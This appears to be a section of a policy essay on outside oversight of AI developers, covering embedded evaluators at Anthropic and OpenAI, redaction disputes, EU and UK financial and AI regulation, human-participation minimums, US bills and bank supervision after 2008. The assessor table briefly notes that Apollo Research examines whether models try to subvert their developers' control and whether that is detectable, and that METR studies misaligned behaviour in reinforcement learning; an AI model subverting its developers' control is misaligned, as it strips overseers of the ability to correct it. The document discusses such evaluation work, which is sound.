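Since the autumn of 2026, some outsiders have been able to see these records too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним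 дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of these categories, and says METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Redactions soon became the main dispute. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

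A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the full text. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December because the missing material could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied for the committee that day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's findings, including that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The committee therefore has a serious finding that both METR and Anthropic accept, but it can't check the evidence and has no agreed threshold at which anyone must respond.

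OpenAI made narrower agreements with four assessors and named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
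|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months. They can publish what staff tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
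| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of them |

OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo to redact confidential information, though both may explain publicly how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

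Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before Anthropic announced the terms, objecting that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The last objection seems to me the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while an AI company can decline a test. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns similarly in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments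 could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Even with more authority, each evaluator would still look at one company at a time. But for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models during the same month. The report assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies, not how the four companies' models might fail together outside them. An evaluator with the same access could, however, give models from all four companies the same loan applications and count the errors they share before any lender buys the models.

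### What financial regulators can demand

Financial regulators can collect data without a company's permission. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register that lists its contracts for digital services and the subcontractors behind its most important functions. National authorities pass the registers to the three EU agencies that supervise banking, insurance and securities markets. Those agencies designate *critical* suppliers based on how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are and how easily they could replace it.

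The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds. EU supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and demand information from it. If it refuses, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The supervisors' recommendations do not bind the supplier, but national authorities can order banks to stop using it as a last resort.

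If the ten lenders were EU banks, their registers would show that six depend on model A. If the suppliers of A and B both rented the same underlying model, the entries for subcontractors might show that too. But a lender that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers has no service contract to register, and the law may not cover lenders that aren't banks. The registers also can't measure error diversity, because they record who supplies whom, not how the systems behave.

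The UK has a similar regime for *critical third parties*, whose rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then require the supplier to test its resilience and report incidents. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

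### What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act applies its rules on "systemic risk" to individual models rather than to the ecosystem. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The rules cover a model by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of business users. The Act treats 10,000 business users in the EU as a sign of high impact.

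Suppose five models each serve 9,000 businesses, were trained with less computing than the threshold, and make nearly identical mistakes. Together they could do more damage than one model with 10,000 business users, but neither their training compute nor their user counts would bring any of them under the rules. Still, the number of users is the closest the Act comes to measuring dependence.

Companies whose models do qualify must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harm. These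 duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

The Act separately requires suppliers of high-risk systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. But in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for such systems from August of that year to December 2027, so in practice suppliers of lending models won't have this duty until then.

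Incident reporting, even when it applies, will catch sudden harm better than gradual loss. If model A illegally discriminates against some applicants, its supplier may have to report that. If the model wrongly refuses creditworthy people for reasons the law doesn't forbid, or if officers gradually stop reading files, there may be no incident to report.

### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux go further towards measuring the whole ecosystem. They recommend that governments and organisations track how many people and how many AIs belong to the groups that can settle a decision, over time and across different areas of society. For democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure, they want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in every such group. They also suggest that NIST could treat the make-up of these groups as a dimension of AI risk, alongside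 reliability and security.

Such a minimum needs careful wording. Suppose a committee of three humans and two AIs needs three votes to make a decision, so every winning group includes at least one human. If a new law requires at least two, the committee could comply by raising the threshold to four votes, because any four members include at least two humans. But any four also include at least one AI, so the three humans could no longer decide alone. A better rule would also require that the humans be able to decide without the AIs.

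Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. Governments, companies and researchers could use the "agency audits" that RAND is developing. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux names three trends to watch: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI controls.

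An audit of each new model would share a weakness with existing safety tests, because human influence depends on where people install a model as much as on the model itself. The same system might advise one bank's loan officers and replace another's. Auditors could warn before release of what the model makes possible, but someone would need to repeat the audit at the banks. No regulator has yet adopted a threshold based on these recommendations.

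### Three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress for regulating advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version, which would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on the developer's size. It also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in force but set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act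 would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Their access, unlike METR's, would not depend on the company's goodwill. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

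All three bills would give someone authority, which embedded evaluators lack. But the bills regulate developers and their models, and none of the provisions that Transformer describes would measure how much a sector depends on one model or how much influence people keep. A lending sector could lose every loan officer who knows how to judge an application while each of its models passed federal review. But the new regulator would oversee several companies, so Congress could add measuring shared errors and common dependencies to its duties without creating another body.

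### The case against acting

Nobody is in charge of an AI ecosystem as a whole, even when there is good data about it. A company that supplies a model to lenders might also sell it to hospitals and insurers, which have their own regulators. A fault in the model could then do too little harm in each sector for any regulator to act, but still do great damage in total. Starting with one sector, such as lending, doesn't solve this, but it is practical because a lending supervisor already has legal powers, knows which firms it oversees and can count their decisions. Other regulators could then compare their registers with the lending supervisor's.

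Limits on AI influence also cost money. If a rule required officers at the ten lenders to read one file in five, the reading would take them 100 working days. Customers would face higher charges or slower answers, and some would go to lenders the rule doesn't cover. A firm could also meet a minimum for human participation by relabelling its AI from decision-maker to adviser, without changing who determines the result. These are good reasons to limit such rules to decisions where a mistake is serious or hard to undo, and to check who could change an outcome instead of relying on job titles.

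Competition between countries is a harder problem. Suppose two countries each gain 8 units if both limit AI influence and 5 if neither does. If only one does, it gains 3 and the other gains 10. Each country is then better off without limits, whatever its rival does. Now suppose a country with limits can close its market to a rival without them, reducing the rival's gain by 4. A country that abandoned a joint agreement would then gain 6 instead of 8, so both have a reason to comply. This penalty wouldn't lead either country to adopt limits first, because it would gain 3 instead of 5 by doing so. The penalty also works only if each country can tell whether the other is complying, so shared measures would be useful for verifying an agreement as well as for domestic policy.

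Politicians have begun to ask about this. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) includes questions for the companies, such as what prevents competition between firms or countries from producing "a race to the bottom in safety". In Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026), a written question and answer in the UK Parliament, the government points to the Prime Minister's call for international agreement on four guardrails and promises details of new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The dispute over METR's report suggests that verification will be difficult. Anthropic withheld the evidence because it could help competitors, so competition makes companies less willing to allow outside checks, while also making those checks more necessary.

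Finally, measurements alone can't determine the threshold at which a supervisor should act. An audit might find that all the available models wrongly refuse 2 percent of creditworthy applicants, but whether that is too many depends on how much harm a refusal does, what a remedy costs and who should pay. Researchers can show what each possible threshold would require, and leave the choice to people who answer to the public.

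### What bank supervisors built after 2008

Bank supervisors faced several of these problems when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. They struggled to work out who was exposed to it, partly because firms recorded the same company under different names. The G20 countries later backed a standard 20-character code for each company, so that records from different banks and countries would identify it the same way.

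AI models could have a similar code that names the model each was built on. A supervisor could then use the codes to find products that have different brand names but are built on the same model. Test results would also need common rules. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. A useful code would therefore identify that software too.

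Supervisors also began to measure how much each large bank matters to the world's financial system. An international committee scores banks on their size, connections, complexity, activity across borders and how hard they would be to replace. A bank's score is roughly its share of the total for all large banks, averaged across these five measures. Banks that score 1.3 percent or more must normally hold extra capital, and those with higher scores must hold more. The committee had to choose the cut-off because the data didn't determine it. Banks and governments have used the system for more than a decade.

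Each score still describes a single bank, although it compares that bank with the whole. Credit Suisse was on the list and still had to be rescued in 2023. Bank supervisors also had an advantage that AI regulators mostly lack, because a bank needs a licence to operate and so can't refuse to hand over its figures. In most countries an AI developer needs no licence, and much of what regulators know about its unreleased models comes from what it has agreed to show them.
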